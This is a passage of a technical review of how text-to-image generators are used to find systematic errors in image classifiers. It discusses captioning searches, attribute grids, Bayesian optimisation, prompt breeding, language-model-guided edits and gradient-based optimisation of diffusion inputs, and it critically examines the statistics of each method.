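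Adding an object to a prompt can also change other parts of the image, so a higher failure rate does not prove that the object is the cause. For example, adding a flower to a prompt for a fly may lead the generator to draw a hoverfly, a kind of fly that looks like a bee and feeds on flowers. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) acknowledge a similar problem in *CNS-Bench*, a benchmark that adds weather and style changes to generated images. They cannot always attribute a failure to the change they intended, because of biases in their generator's training data.

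*Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) provides separate evidence that flowers matter in this case. It uses a classifier's gradient to edit an image so that the classifier becomes more confident in a chosen class. When the chosen class was "bee", adding flower features without a bee raised the confidence of three ImageNet classifiers, probably because photographs of bees often show a flower much larger than the bee.

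### Other generators and real photographs

To check whether the failures depended on some peculiarity of Imagen, Wiles and colleagues repeated the fly and crayfish comparisons with 30 images per prompt from each of two other generators, DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion. They also collected 30 photographs for each of four Google Image Search queries: "fly", "fly on flower", "crayfish" and "crayfish in net".

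The table gives the number of errors out of 30 without and with the added phrase. For DALL·E 2 and the photographs, it counts only errors in which the classifier gave the chosen wrong label. For Stable Diffusion, Wiles and colleagues report only a number of "failures". The p-values, calculated here from their counts, come from a two-sided Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the added phrase made no difference.

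| Source | Fly, then on a flower | p | Crayfish, then in a net | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2 | 0, then 9 | 0.002 | 0, then 4 | 0.11 |
| Stable Diffusion | 1, then 2 | 1.0 | 4, then 16 | 0.002 |
| Photographs | 0, then 2 | 0.49 | 0, then 4 | 0.11 |

Neither photograph result is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. With two bee errors among 60 photographs, the chance that both fall in the flower group is 30/60 × 29/59, or about 0.25, and the chance that both fall in the same group, whichever it is, is about 0.5. For the other comparison, which had four errors, the same calculations give 0.056 and 0.11. The two comparisons together give a p-value of about 0.03, so the photographs support the claim only weakly. The evidence from the other generators is stronger, although each clearly confirms only one of the two failures.

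In a larger check, Wiles and colleagues downloaded the first 100 photographs for each query in the 36 additional pairs and ran five ResNet-50s on them. For six pairs, the networks gave some of the photographs the wrong label, and did so more often with the longer query. The share of robins labelled as hummingbirds rose from 1.1 to 10.3 percent when the query was for a flying robin. The share of lighthouses labelled as submarines rose from 0.4 to 2.7 percent when the query was for a lighthouse on a small island at the horizon.

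For the other 30 pairs, the rate was zero with both queries. Wiles and colleagues suggest that 100 photographs were too few. That is a reasonable explanation for failures that occur less than 1 percent of the time, but not for the most frequent ones. The original network labelled 42 percent of generated images of white, fluffy feather boas as Maltese dogs. This rate is rough because it seems to be based on 5 failures in 12 images, but even a true rate of 15 percent would have produced about 15 failures in 100 photographs. Either the search engine returned few photographs that matched the caption, or some of these failures are specific to Imagen's images.

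### Large sets of failures

The same pipeline can produce many failures if it starts from captions likely to cause errors. Wiles and colleagues started with ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 real photographs that others had collected because classifiers get them wrong. Flamingo described each photograph in at most two sentences, and Imagen generated up to a thousand images per description. The researchers kept the misclassified images, up to a limit per description. This gave 12,332 failures for a ResNet-50 and 9,536 for a vision transformer.

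Many of these failures transfer to other classifiers. A second ResNet-50, trained identically from a different random start, failed on 78 percent of the first one's failures. The figure for the vision transformers was 77 percent. Three networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger collection, failed on 39 to 53 percent of the ResNet set and 50 to 61 percent of the transformer set. These figures may be somewhat too high, because an image that shows the wrong object counts as a failure for any accurate classifier.

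The FID to ImageNet's test photographs was 48.3 for the ResNet failures, 53.9 for the transformer failures and 56.6 for ImageNet-A. By this measure, the generated failures are slightly closer to ordinary ImageNet photographs than the real photographs in ImageNet-A are. Some of the distance is probably unrelated to realism, because ImageNet-A covers only 200 of ImageNet's thousand classes and the generated sets started from its captions.

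Some of the failures may occur because the background resembles training photographs of the wrong class. The transformer gave the label "snail" to a generated image of a mushroom with human skin and grass in the background. Wiles and colleagues found that the ten training images closest to it in the transformer's feature space were all snails with similar backgrounds, while the ten closest mushrooms had no such backgrounds. The nearest neighbours of a flagpole labelled "ski" all showed skis, with snow on the ground and a blue sky.

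Wiles and colleagues retrained the transformer with generated failures as 5 percent of each batch. Its accuracy on held-out failures rose from 5.6 to 88.1 percent, while its accuracy on ImageNet fell by half a percentage point. The held-out images came from the same generator and the same set of captions as the training failures, so the result does not establish that the retrained network is better on photographs of the same scenes.

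*ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) later added the human check that these large sets lacked. It used Stable Diffusion to generate images of 113 kinds of object with 547 different backgrounds, textures and materials. It kept only images that four classifiers all got wrong, and people then removed those that did not show the intended object, leaving 4,835. ResNet-101, which was not one of the four classifiers, got 12.6 percent of these right, compared with 67.7 percent on ImageNet. The accuracy of MiniGPT-4, a model that answers questions about images, fell by 16.8 points even though it had only two labels to choose from. These scores are low partly because the images were selected for being misclassified, so they do not estimate how often these models fail on, say, a bench in a swimming pool.

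### Generated images are often easier

The classifier's failure rate on ImageNet's test photographs was 8 percent for flies, 16 percent for Persian cats and 18 percent for crayfish, compared with 0.48, 0.11 and 0.93 percent on Imagen's baseline images. Wiles and colleagues suggest that the generator produces more typical, conservative pictures than photographers take. The classifier gave none of the test photographs the chosen wrong labels, but with about 50 photographs per class, that rules out only rates above roughly 6 percent.

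Easy baseline images also exaggerate the effect of a caption. Asking for a flying robin raised the hummingbird error more than 2,000-fold on generated images, but the error rose about ninefold on photographs. For lighthouses labelled as submarines, the increase was 308-fold on generated images and about sevenfold on photographs. Most of the difference in both cases comes from the baseline, where the error was far rarer on generated images. The ratios are useful for ranking captions, but not for estimating how much worse a classifier would do in the real scene.

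Later work with other generators mostly agrees. CLIP, a model that matches images to text, correctly classified about 94 to 96 percent of Zhang and colleagues' generated images before they selected the hard ones, despite the unusual backgrounds and materials. On ImageNet, it correctly classified 74.6 percent. Dünkel and colleagues found the opposite for a ResNet-50, which correctly classified only 68 percent of Stable Diffusion images from a plain prompt, and 74 percent after they tuned the text embeddings to imitate ImageNet. Unlike Wiles and colleagues, they considered only the top label and counted confusions between related classes as errors.

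More recent generators have not solved the problem. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues, 2026) compared thirteen open text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2025, using 200 ImageNet classes. Classifiers trained on photographs were more accurate on images from newer models. But classifiers trained on the newer models' images did worse on real photographs, which shows that those images lack variety. A ResNet-50 was right on 73.0 percent of real test photographs after training on photographs, 45.5 percent after training on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022), and only 9.9 percent after training on images from Qwen-Image (2025).

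These results are for prompts that contain only the class name. Detailed captions made the images more varied and brought them closer to the range of real photographs, especially for the newer models. Using a recent generator will therefore probably affect the pipeline's baseline step most, giving fewer and less varied failures per thousand images. The step that tests detailed captions should be less affected.

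Human ratings give a more favourable view of recent progress. In *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025) showed raters two sets of eight images and asked which varied more in a named attribute, such as the colour of apples. Imagen 3 and Flux 1.1 did at least as well as every other model tested, including the older Imagen 2.5. The study, which Wiles co-authored, still describes current models' output as often homogeneous. The two findings are compatible, since a model can draw apples in more colours and still omit the clutter, odd angles and poor lighting of real photographs.

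The error rate on generated images is still informative about the error rate on real ones. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) used a generator to recreate photographs of four kinds of big cat and four kinds of bear, then compared networks' error rates on the real and generated versions. Networks with a higher error on generated images tended to have a higher error on real ones. However, some networks had a low error on generated images and a high error on real ones.

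### Failures the search misses

The search can show that a failure exists but not that none remain. In an example from Wiles and colleagues' own results, the search for Persian cats settled on a green background, which raised the snow leopard error to 0.0032 percent. The phrase "it is walking in the snow", which the search did not find, raised that error to 0.016 percent, five times as high, and raised the overall failure rate to 8.15 percent.

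The search can describe only the failures it has collected. Snow made the snow leopard error about 73 times as common as on baseline images. If one in 1,500 of the generator's Persian cat images showed snow from prompts that didn't mention it, only about one of the 20 collected failures would show snow. If snow were rarer than that, probably none of them would, and Flamingo would have no snow to describe. Some scenes are rarer still. ImageNet's training set includes a photograph of a lawnmower falling from the sky, a scene that a generator might almost never produce from the prompt "a realistic photograph of a lawnmower".

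The generator's biases also affect the search. For example, it generates too many blue crayfish, which Wiles and colleagues compare to the large number of dogs in ImageNet. They propose either prompting more carefully, which requires expert knowledge, or replacing random sampling with an active search for prompts that cause failures.

Some apparent classifier failures are the generator's mistakes. Wiles and colleagues generated ten images for each of 200 classes and found that 3.95 percent did not show the right class. Most of these showed a closely related class, which the rule for counting failures often excludes, but 1.45 percent of all images showed something from a different WordNet family, such as a maraca instead of an ocarina. Porcupine was the only class the generator consistently got wrong. Ambiguous class names also cause errors, since a "walking stick" can be a cane or an insect.

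Finally, some failures are hard to put into words. The classifier labelled one image of a crayfish as a chainlink fence, and Wiles and colleagues say the reason is obvious from the image. Flamingo's caption described the crayfish as orange, facing the camera and having two antennae. This was accurate but left out whatever had caused the error. New images generated from such a caption may not reproduce the failure, and the search would then discard the failure even though the original image shows a real weakness.

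## Searching over text descriptions

The captioning search starts from failures already found, so it can miss scenes that the generator rarely produces unless prompted, such as a Persian cat in snow. Another approach is to write the descriptions first, generate images from each one and measure how well the classifier does on them. This works with a closed generator, since only the prompt changes. Choosing the prompts is the hard part, because five attributes with a handful of values each give thousands of combinations, and each one needs a dozen or more images.

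### A grid of attributes

*Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, by a group at Bosch, presents PromptAttack. The method starts from an operational design domain, a safety engineer's list of the conditions under which a system has to work. For pictures of minivans, the group listed 4 viewpoints, 4 sizes, 13 colours, 6 kinds of weather and 15 backgrounds. A template turns each combination into a prompt, such as "rear view of small orange minivan in front of snowy forest".

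The lists allow 18,720 combinations, or about 300,000 images at 16 per combination. To avoid most of that work, the group used combinatorial testing, a software engineering technique that selects a small set of combinations in which every choice of values for any three attributes occurs at least once. If a classifier fails on anything orange in a snowy forest, at least one selected prompt will contain orange, snow and forest, whatever its viewpoint and size. The set had 1,230 prompts, which is close to the minimum because colour, weather and background alone have 1,170 combinations and each prompt can cover only one of them. The set may not include a failure that needs four or five particular values, since it contains only about one in fifteen of all combinations.

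Stable Diffusion then generates 16 images per prompt. PromptAttack ranks the prompts by the median, over the images x, of

1 − f(y | x) for any failure, or f(t | x) for a particular wrong label t,

where f(y | x) is the classifier's probability for the correct label y. The median protects against images that show the wrong thing. Up to seven bad images out of 16 cannot push it outside the range of the good ones. The drawback is that it can hide failures that affect a minority of images. If a classifier were certain that 4 of 16 minivans were snowplows and certain that the other 12 were not, the failure rate would be 25 percent and the median snowplow probability would be zero. PromptAttack detects an error of that size only if the classifier's confidence also shifts on images that it still gets right.

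PromptAttack uses the classifier's outputs only to rank a fixed list of prompts, not to choose which prompt to try next. One advantage is that the same images can be reused for any number of classifiers and wrong labels. The Bosch group examined five ImageNet classifiers and eleven wrong labels.

### Coverage and planted errors

To see how much plain sampling leaves out, the Bosch group generated 40,000 images from the prompt "An image of a car" and 40,000 from prompts that cycled through 100 combinations of colour, background and body type. They used CLIP to classify each image by combination. With the explicit prompts, every combination made up at least 0.5 percent of the images, where an even split would give 1 percent. With the plain prompt, the rarest combination made up less than 0.01 percent, the bound one would get if none of the 40,000 images showed it. CLIP's label matched the explicit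 prompt about 89 percent of the time.

The group then planted faults in a classifier to check whether PromptAttack would find them. They built the classifier from CLIP, and it labels an image "car" or "truck" by comparing it with a short text for each. To plant a fault on red vans in forests, for example, they added texts for a red car, a car in a forest and a van, so that the classifier leaned toward "truck" when an image matched all three. They planted 20 such faults, one at a time, and recorded where PromptAttack ranked the faulty combination among the 100. With 16 or more images per combination, the ranking was close to optimal.

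Image quality mattered surprisingly little. Five denoising steps were enough, even though using so few visibly degrades the pictures. Faithfulness to the prompt mattered more. Stable Diffusion 1.5 did much better than two later versions, whose images had the car's colour leaking into the background.

However, the conditions favored the method, because each planted fault was exactly one cell of the grid and PromptAttack tried every cell. The test therefore does not show whether PromptAttack would find faults that a combinatorial selection would skip or that the attributes do not describe.

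### An orange minivan in the snow

The clearest finding on ImageNet classifiers involved images of an orange minivan in a snowy forest. VGG16, an older convolutional network, labelled 25 percent of them as snowplows, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, did the same for 30 percent (300 of 1,000). Changing the size, colour or background alone did not mislead the transformer, but changing all three together did. The Bosch group suggest that this happens because snowplows are more often orange and more often found in snowy forests than minivans are, and because a rear view hides the missing plough.

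ConvNeXt-B, a newer convolutional network, labelled only 1 percent of the same images as snowplows. This is good evidence that most of the images do show minivans, since guessing would not produce the right label so consistently.

The group also picked 16 matching photographs from LAION-5B, a large collection of captioned web images. Each classifier labelled between 6 and 8 of them as snowplows, so the failure also occurs on real photographs, although the group did not report a comparison with photographs of minivans in ordinary surroundings. The difference between the classifiers on generated images mostly disappeared on these photographs. ConvNeXt-B got 6 of the 16 wrong, which is consistent with a true error rate of about 15 to 65 percent but not with 1 percent. A tester who chose ConvNeXt-B for its results on generated images would have been too optimistic.

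A prompt can also be a misleading description of the failure it produces. ResNet-50's strongest confusion between minivans and police vans came from a prompt for a large green minivan in front of a "lightning house", but the generator usually drew a well-lit scene with no lightning. The snowplow prompt specified rear views, but the images showed both rear and side views.

In a second search, the group looked for cases where a classifier labels people as apes, a racist error. For one classifier trained on 21,000 labels, they compared only the scores for "homo" and "ape". With a prompt for an old African man with long hair, "ape" scored higher in up to 25 percent of images. The images looked very similar and did not represent the whole group named in the prompt, so the researchers think the error affects a narrower subgroup.

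### Learning which attributes matter

If a classifier is less accurate on the first few combinations that include snow, it makes sense to test more combinations with snow. *Efficient Exploration of Image Classifier Failures with Bayesian Optimization and Text-to-Image Models* does this with Bayesian optimisation. Le Coz, Herbin and Adjed, who had earlier searched the StyleSpace of a digit generator, wrote the paper with Ouertatani. Bayesian optimisation is a family of methods for finding the maximum or minimum of a function that takes a lot of time or compute to evaluate. It fits a faster model, called the surrogate, to the results so far. An acquisition rule then uses the surrogate's predictions to choose the next evaluation.

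The classifier decides whether an image shows a dog by adding up the probabilities that an ImageNet transformer assigns to 119 breeds. It is more than 99 percent accurate on ImageNet's validation photographs. The prompts vary in weather, location, time of day, colour and viewpoint. There are 1,032 prompts after excluding impossible combinations such as sun at night.

The surrogate predicts the accuracy on a combination s as a constant plus one weight for each attribute value:

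predicted accuracy(s) = b + w(weather) + w(location) + w(time) + w(colour) + w(viewpoint).

There are only 24 possible values, so only 24 weights to learn. The fitting method, Lasso, minimises the squared prediction error plus a penalty on the absolute size of the weights. The penalty sets unhelpful weights to zero. The search starts with 10 random combinations. It fits the weights, selects a new combination, generates 50 images of it, measures the accuracy and fits the weights again.

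The best-known acquisition rule, expected improvement, scores a combination s by the average value of max(a* − a(s), 0), where a* is the lowest accuracy found so far and a(s) is the unknown accuracy on s. Computing this average requires an estimate of the uncertainty in a(s), but Lasso predicts only a single number. Le Coz's team describe their rule as inspired by expected improvement. It picks the combination with the largest predicted improvement over the current best, which, with a single-number prediction, is the one with the lowest predicted accuracy. Unlike expected improvement, this rule never favors a combination because its accuracy is especially uncertain.

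To compare search methods, the team first measured accuracy on all 1,032 combinations, which took about 200 hours on one graphics processor. Each method could then look up results in a table. The goal was to find the 103 combinations with the lowest accuracy, a tenth of the total. The paper gives two different figures for how many tests Bayesian optimisation needed, about 300 and about 40 percent of the total, or 413. The figures below for random selection come from a short calculation, and those for images and time assume 50 images per combination.

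| Method | Combinations tested to find all 103 | Images | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test everything | 1,032 | 51,600 | 200 |
| Random selection | about 1,023 | 51,200 | 198 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 300 to 413 | 15,000 to 20,700 | 60 to 80 |

The saving is thus a factor of 2.5 to 3.5. Finding all 103 combinations is a harsh target for random selection, but it also does badly on easier targets. After 300 tests, it would have found about 30 of them. The image counts include only images that CLIP matched more closely to their own prompt than to any other prompt in the domain. For some combinations, the team had to generate hundreds of images to get 50 that passed this filter. Chance also partly decides which combinations count as the worst tenth, because at 90 percent accuracy, an estimate from 50 images has a standard error of about four points.

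Combinatorial testing did little better than random selection in this comparison. This counts less against the method than it seems to, because a covering set spreads its prompts evenly regardless of the classifier's answers. The set is meant to test every pair or triple of values, and the comparison did not measure that coverage. Coverage may also have been less complete than the team intended. They describe one set of 61 combinations as three-way, but location, colour and weather alone have up to 224 combinations, so 61 prompts cannot contain every triple.

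### Breeding prompts

A genetic algorithm was nearly as efficient as Bayesian optimisation in the dog experiment, and it doesn't need a surrogate. In *Natural Language Induced Adversarial Images*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2024) used one with Midjourney, a commercial generator that outsiders can use only through prompts. Their template has slots for the number of animals, their colour, appearance and gesture, the background, the weather and the viewing angle. The search begins with 20 random prompts, and those with higher scores are more likely to become parents. A child takes each word from one of its two parents, and a few words change at random. Each round also deletes two of the worst prompt's words from the word lists, which cut the number of queries from 201 to 127.

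After eight generations, ResNet-101 misclassified 84.7 percent of the images, averaged over ten animals. The figure was 36.5 percent for random words, 37.6 percent for combinatorial testing and 4.1 percent for plain prompts. This is a second case in which a covering set produced hardly more errors than random selection.

The score of a prompt was its error rate plus a small bonus for images that CLIP scored as similar to "a photo of a cat", or whichever animal the prompt named. Ten volunteers rated from 1 to 10 how clearly the images showed the right animal, and the average was 8.1 with the bonus and 3.3 without it. The bonus matters because malformed images are often the easiest errors to find, as they are in the latent space of a small generator.

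Zhu and colleagues also tested the recurring words on photographs. ResNet-101 misclassified 42 percent of 50 Google results for searches such as "A horse in a foggy day", compared with 14 percent of 50 results for random words from the same lists. A difference that large would arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time. This is stronger evidence from photographs than Wiles and colleagues had for flies and crayfish, partly because the errors are much more common.

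### Edits from a language model

The searches so far depend on a list of attributes or words that a person wrote, although Zhu and colleagues note that GPT-4 can extend their list to new tasks. A language model can also write a separate description for each photograph. In *LANCE*, Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023) had one model caption a test photograph and another change a single element of the caption, such as the background or an adjective. Stable Diffusion then edited the photograph to match the new caption. On 15 ImageNet classes, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 79.9 to 74.0 percent, and that of three other models fell by 4 to 8 points.

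LANCE includes two checks that are useful for judging later work. Regenerating the photographs without any edit changed accuracy by less than half a point, so the generator itself was not causing the errors. When 15 people were asked about 50 of the edited images, the original label was still plausible for 95 percent. But LANCE does not use the classifier's answers to choose its edits, and its editing method needs an open generator.

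Song, Go and Jung (2026), in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, add the missing feedback. Their method, Adversarial Scenario Attack, scores an edit p of a photograph with the correct label y by the margin

J(p) = (highest score of any wrong label) − (score of y),

where both scores come from the classifier's output for the edited image. J is above zero exactly when the classifier is wrong. Suppose the correct label has a probability of 0.70 and the best rival 0.20, so that J is −0.50. If adding fog changes these to 0.45 and 0.40, J rises to −0.05. The label is the same as before, but the search now knows that fog is worth pursuing.

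Each round has four steps:

1. Gemma 4 E4B, a small open language model that also accepts images, receives the photograph, the correct label and a record of earlier edits with their scores. It proposes one change of background, one of weather or atmosphere, and one of material or colour.
2. An image editor, FLUX.2 klein, carries out each edit separately, and the classifier scores the results.
3. The search takes the edit with the highest J and adds the other two in turn, joined by "and". It keeps an addition only if J rises.
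4. The record then labels the best single edit as the winner and the others as losers. In the next round, Gemma has instructions to write more specific versions of the winner and to avoid what the losers have in common. The best combined edit also carries over.

Whenever J rises above zero, Gemma compares the edited image with the original to check whether the edit looks natural and keeps the main object. The search ends if Gemma accepts the image. Otherwise, the search adds Gemma's reason for rejecting it to the record and continues, up to a limit of 100 classifier queries per photograph.

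The table gives the share of photographs for which the search succeeded, the average number of queries in successful searches, and the best result among four earlier query-based attacks.

| Classifier | Success | Queries | Best earlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.1% | 9.1 | 82.6% |
| ConvNeXt | 87.2% | 13.8 | 49.4% |
| Swin-B, a transformer | 89.3% | 12.8 | 23.9% |
| MambaVision | 77.9% | 14.5 | 20.9% |
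| Inception-v3, adversarially trained | 97.7% | 6.1 | 52.8% |

The first round takes at most five queries, so the typical search ended within a few rounds. The comparison with earlier attacks is uneven, because most of them can change each pixel only slightly, while this one can replace the whole background. This difference also explains why adversarial training, which prepares a classifier for small pixel changes, gave no visible protection.

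To avoid counting false successes, Song, Go and Jung excluded cases where an edit named another ImageNet class, such as a fence in a new background, and the classifier then predicted that class. Between 0.9 and 6.5 percent of the edits named another class.

The high success rates partly reflect the number of attempts. If each plausible edit had an independent 25 percent chance of causing an error, nine random edits would produce at least one error for 92 percent of photographs. A success rate of 94 percent therefore does not mean that the classifier usually fails when the background or the weather changes.

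Validity is a greater concern because the same language model proposes the edits and judges whether the results look natural, so a mistaken idea of what an object looks like can affect both steps. The search also tends to select images that the judge wrongly accepts, because an edit that ruins the object will usually fool the classifier, and the search ends as soon as Gemma accepts one such image. The researchers support their claim of naturalness with this judge and with automated measures of image quality and similarity, not with human ratings. In Zhu and colleagues' study, volunteers gave images from an unconstrained search 3.3 out of 10, which shows how far such images can drift from the intended class.

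### How much of the error comes from the edit?

Song, Go and Jung also tested whether an edit found on one photograph works on others. They applied the successful edits, word for word, to 50 new photographs of the same class, covering 430 classes and 21,500 photographs. On average, eleven classifiers misclassified 43.4 percent of the edited photographs when the edits came from a search against Swin-B, 43.8 percent for ConvNeXt and 41.8 percent for ViM, a network from the same family as MambaVision. They conclude that classifiers have reusable weaknesses to natural changes.

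These percentages include errors unrelated to the edits. They are the number of edited photographs the classifier gets wrong divided by 21,500, without subtracting the errors it made on the same photographs before editing. Such errors are not rare, as the second column below shows. That column is calculated from the ImageNet accuracies that PyTorch's *Models and pre-trained weights* lists for ready-trained versions of several of these classifiers. The other columns show the error rates when edits from the search against Swin-B are reused. The simplest version leaves out the guidance on kinds of edit, the feedback about winners and losers, and the combining of edits.

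| Classifier | No edit | Simplest version | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 19–24% | 33% | 49% |
| Inception-v3 | 23% | 38% | 54% |
| ViT-B | 19% | 28% | 40% |
| Swin-B | 16% | 27% | 37% |
| ConvNeXt | 16–17% | 25% | 34% |

The subtraction is only approximate, because the second column covers all thousand classes and the classifier versions may differ. It suggests that the edits added roughly 17 to 31 points, with the simplest version accounting for about half of that increase. The effect is real but much smaller than the 43 percent figure implies.

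Even the advantage over the simplest version is hard to interpret, because when a search found no successful edit for a class, all 50 photographs of that class counted as correct. The full method succeeds more often, so it has edits for more classes. If the simplest version had found edits for only 72 percent of the classes the full method covered, equally harmful edits would have given it 31 percent instead of 43, which would account for the whole observed gap.

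Two controls would help. One is to pass the photographs through the editor without changing anything, as Prabhu and colleagues did with their generator. The other is to check that the reused edits are valid on the new photographs, which the reuse experiment as described does not do. Gemma approved each edit on the photograph it was written for, but an instruction that suits one picture of a teapot may spoil another.

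The results also raise doubts about whether the weaknesses are specific to individual classifiers. Edits from the search against Swin-B caused fewer errors on Swin-B than on the average classifier. Error rates on MambaVision were between 31 and 32 percent whichever of the three classifiers had guided the search. The reused edits therefore seem to describe scenes that are hard for classifiers in general. Such edits are useful for building a test set but reveal little about what is wrong with any one classifier.

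### Where the hypotheses come from

All of these methods test hypotheses of the form "the classifier does worse when the image shows X". They differ in who or what writes the hypotheses and in which ones they leave untested.

| Method | Source of the hypotheses | Use of the classifier's answers | Easily missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptAttack | An expert's list of attributes | Rank a fixed set of prompts | Four-way and five-way combinations; errors on a minority of images |
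| Bayesian optimisation | An expert's list of attributes | Choose the next combination | Combinations that are hard for a reason of their own |
| Adversarial Scenario Attack | A language model, within three kinds of edit | Guide and combine the next edits | Other kinds of change; further weaknesses after the first success |

A surrogate that adds up separate effects can miss failures like the minivan's, where each change had almost no effect by itself. It would have had little to learn from until the search happened to test the right combination. Le Coz's team acknowledge this kind of limitation. On their dog classifier, a random forest predicted accuracy no better than Lasso, even though it can represent interactions between attributes, so such failures were probably uncommon there. A sensible compromise would be to start with a covering set, which tests every triple once, and then use the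 surrogate to choose later tests.

All three methods would probably miss a crayfish in a net. Nets are on neither of the experts' lists, and a net isn't a background, a type of weather or a material of the crayfish. The captioning search found this case because it took the description from the failures.

Language models can suggest more possibilities than a short list holds, but they have biases of their own. Li and colleagues' agent proposes an attribute that a vision model may rely on, generates ten images with it and ten without, and revises its hypothesis if the scores don't differ as predicted. The researchers tested the agent on 130 models with planted dependences. Its descriptions predicted a model's behaviour less well when the dependence went against common associations, as in an apron detector that responds more strongly when the wearer is a man. The researchers suspect that the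 underlying language model's priors narrow the range of hypotheses.

The same agent tends to stop too early. When a planted model required two attributes together, such as a wooden bench on a beach, the agent found both in four of five cases. When either attribute was enough, it found both in only one of five, probably because it stopped after confirming the first. Adversarial Scenario Attack has the same weakness by design, because it stops at the first accepted failure for each photograph.

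Some failures are hard to put into words, such as those on images that share a geometric layout. For these, the Bosch group suggest giving the generator a sketch of the layout as extra conditioning, or using textual inversion, which learns a new "word" for the prompt from example images. The new word is a vector that matches no existing word, and learning it normally requires gradients through the generator.

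## Optimising a diffusion model's inputs through the whole generation process

A search over text can test only what a person or a language model thinks to write. When the generator and the classifier are both open, a tester can start from an ordinary prompt and use the classifier's gradient to change the generator's inputs. DiG-IN (Augustin et al.) does this with Stable Diffusion and works for any differentiable image classifier.

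### From the classifier's loss to the generator's inputs

With the deterministic sampler DDIM, the image depends on the starting noise z_T, the encoded prompt C and the encoded empty prompt ∅, which the denoising network uses on its second run at each step. DiG-IN gives each of the T steps its own copy of the two encodings and looks for

the z_T, C₁ … C_T and ∅₁ … ∅_T that minimise L( D( z₀(z_T, C₁ … C_T, ∅₁ … ∅_T) ) ).

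Here z₀ is the clean latent from the last step, D is the decoder that turns it into pixels, and L is any loss computed from the classifier's output. All network weights stay fixed.

The separate copies come from the way DiG-IN edits photographs. It first has to reproduce the photograph, using a technique that produces a different ∅ for every step. Augustin and colleagues let C vary between steps too. This makes the search space much larger. Stable Diffusion 1.4 encodes a prompt as 77 vectors of 768 numbers, so two encodings for each of 25 steps contain about 3 million numbers, compared with 16,384 in the starting noise.

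Computing a gradient normally means storing the output of every layer, because the chain rule uses them all. Twenty-five steps require 50 runs of the denoising network, and their layer outputs do not fit in a graphics processor's memory. DiG-IN therefore uses gradient checkpointing, which keeps only the latents between steps, then works backwards from the last step and recomputes each step's layers when they are needed. The gradient is exact, but the recomputation takes time. By a rough count, one update takes as much computation as generating three or four images, so a search of 15 updates takes as much as 45 to 60. Wiles and colleagues needed about 200 plain images to find one misclassified fly, so using the gradient would take less computation if most searches succeeded, but Augustin and colleagues do not report how many did.

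With their settings, nearly all the change is in the encodings rather than the starting noise. The optimiser, Adam, moves each number by a roughly fixed step per update, 0.025 for the encodings and 0.00025 for the noise. After 15 updates, a coordinate of the noise has moved by at most about 0.004, while its standard deviation is 1. The noise therefore remains a typical draw, which avoids the problem that small generators have with latents far from their training distribution. In the search for classifier errors, nothing in the loss keeps the encodings close to the encoding of a real sentence.

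Augustin and colleagues found that the diffusion model mostly prevents the search from ending in a hidden perturbation, but they added a second safeguard. They cut 16 random crops from the image, added a little noise to each and averaged the loss over them. In their example of turning a house finch into a goldfinch, the gradient was scattered over the whole picture until they added the crops, which concentrated it on the bird.

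Other work on optimising a diffusion model's inputs shows that a search can easily improve its score without improving the images as intended. *It's Never Too Late* (2026) adjusts the starting noise to make images of the same prompt differ more. When the objective was perceptual distance, the search sometimes just blurred an image. When the objective was colour variety, the search favoured plain backgrounds. *Direct Trajectory Optimization for Inference-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) optimises the series of latents to match a prompt better. Without the component meant to prevent noise, the method produces a noisy image.

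### Why use a second classifier?

To find errors, DiG-IN maximises the disagreement between two classifiers f and g about a class y:

p_f(y | x) − p_g(y | x).

If the search raised only f's probability for "waffle iron", it could do so most easily by drawing a clearer waffle iron, which reveals no error. The search instead raises the difference between f's probability and g's. A clear waffle iron that gets 0.95 from f and 0.90 from g scores only 0.05, while an image that gets 0.90 from f and 0.05 from g scores 0.85, so the search moves toward images that only f classifies as a waffle iron. The second classifier substitutes for a human judge, much like the auxiliary classifier in Song and colleagues' loss for small generators.

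Disagreement alone does not show which classifier is wrong. When f was an adversarially trained vision transformer and g an ordinary one, the search produced smooth, cartoon-like versions of the object. People would still recognise them, so the ordinary classifier was wrong. In another comparison, a ConvNeXt labelled empty wine glasses "goblet" and a vision transformer labelled them "red wine". Augustin and colleagues count both labels as wrong.

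The search also follows g's gradient, so it could score well by exploiting a weakness in g. To check their main findings, which concern CLIP, the researchers replaced g, originally a ConvNeXt, with a vision transformer. The errors hardly changed, which suggests that they come from CLIP rather than g.

### Waffles, bridges and spoons

Without training on ImageNet's labels, CLIP can act as an ImageNet classifier by picking the class name whose vector is most similar to the image's. DiG-IN started from the prompt "a photograph of" each class and maximised the difference between the outputs of CLIP and the ConvNeXt.

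The search for "waffle iron" produced waffles, and the search for "steel arch bridge" produced a stone bridge, which belongs to ImageNet's class "viaduct". "Wooden spoon" produced a spoon on a wooden table, and "space bar" produced the words "space bar" in front of a picture of outer space. Augustin and colleagues attribute all four errors to the way CLIP combines the words in a class name.

They then searched LAION-5B for real images, using queries such as "an image of a spoon on a wooden table". Many of the results confirmed the errors for bridges and spoons. Some waffles also fooled the ConvNeXt, probably because ImageNet's photographs of waffle irons often include waffles. Few images matched the space bar example. The researchers did not count how many of the retrieved images CLIP got wrong, so we know that the errors occur on real images but not how often.

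They do report that CLIP labels 14 percent of ImageNet's validation photographs of viaducts as steel arch bridges. That is 7 of 50 photographs, which is consistent with a true rate of about 6 to 27 percent. A tester could have found such a common error without a generator, by listing CLIP's most frequent confusions on the validation photographs.

The waffle and the spoon are better evidence for the method. ImageNet has no class for a plain waffle or a metal spoon, so its test photographs are unlikely to expose these errors. They are also a different kind of error, because none of the thousand labels the classifier must choose from is correct and its mistake is to be confident in one.

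### Changing the object and keeping the background

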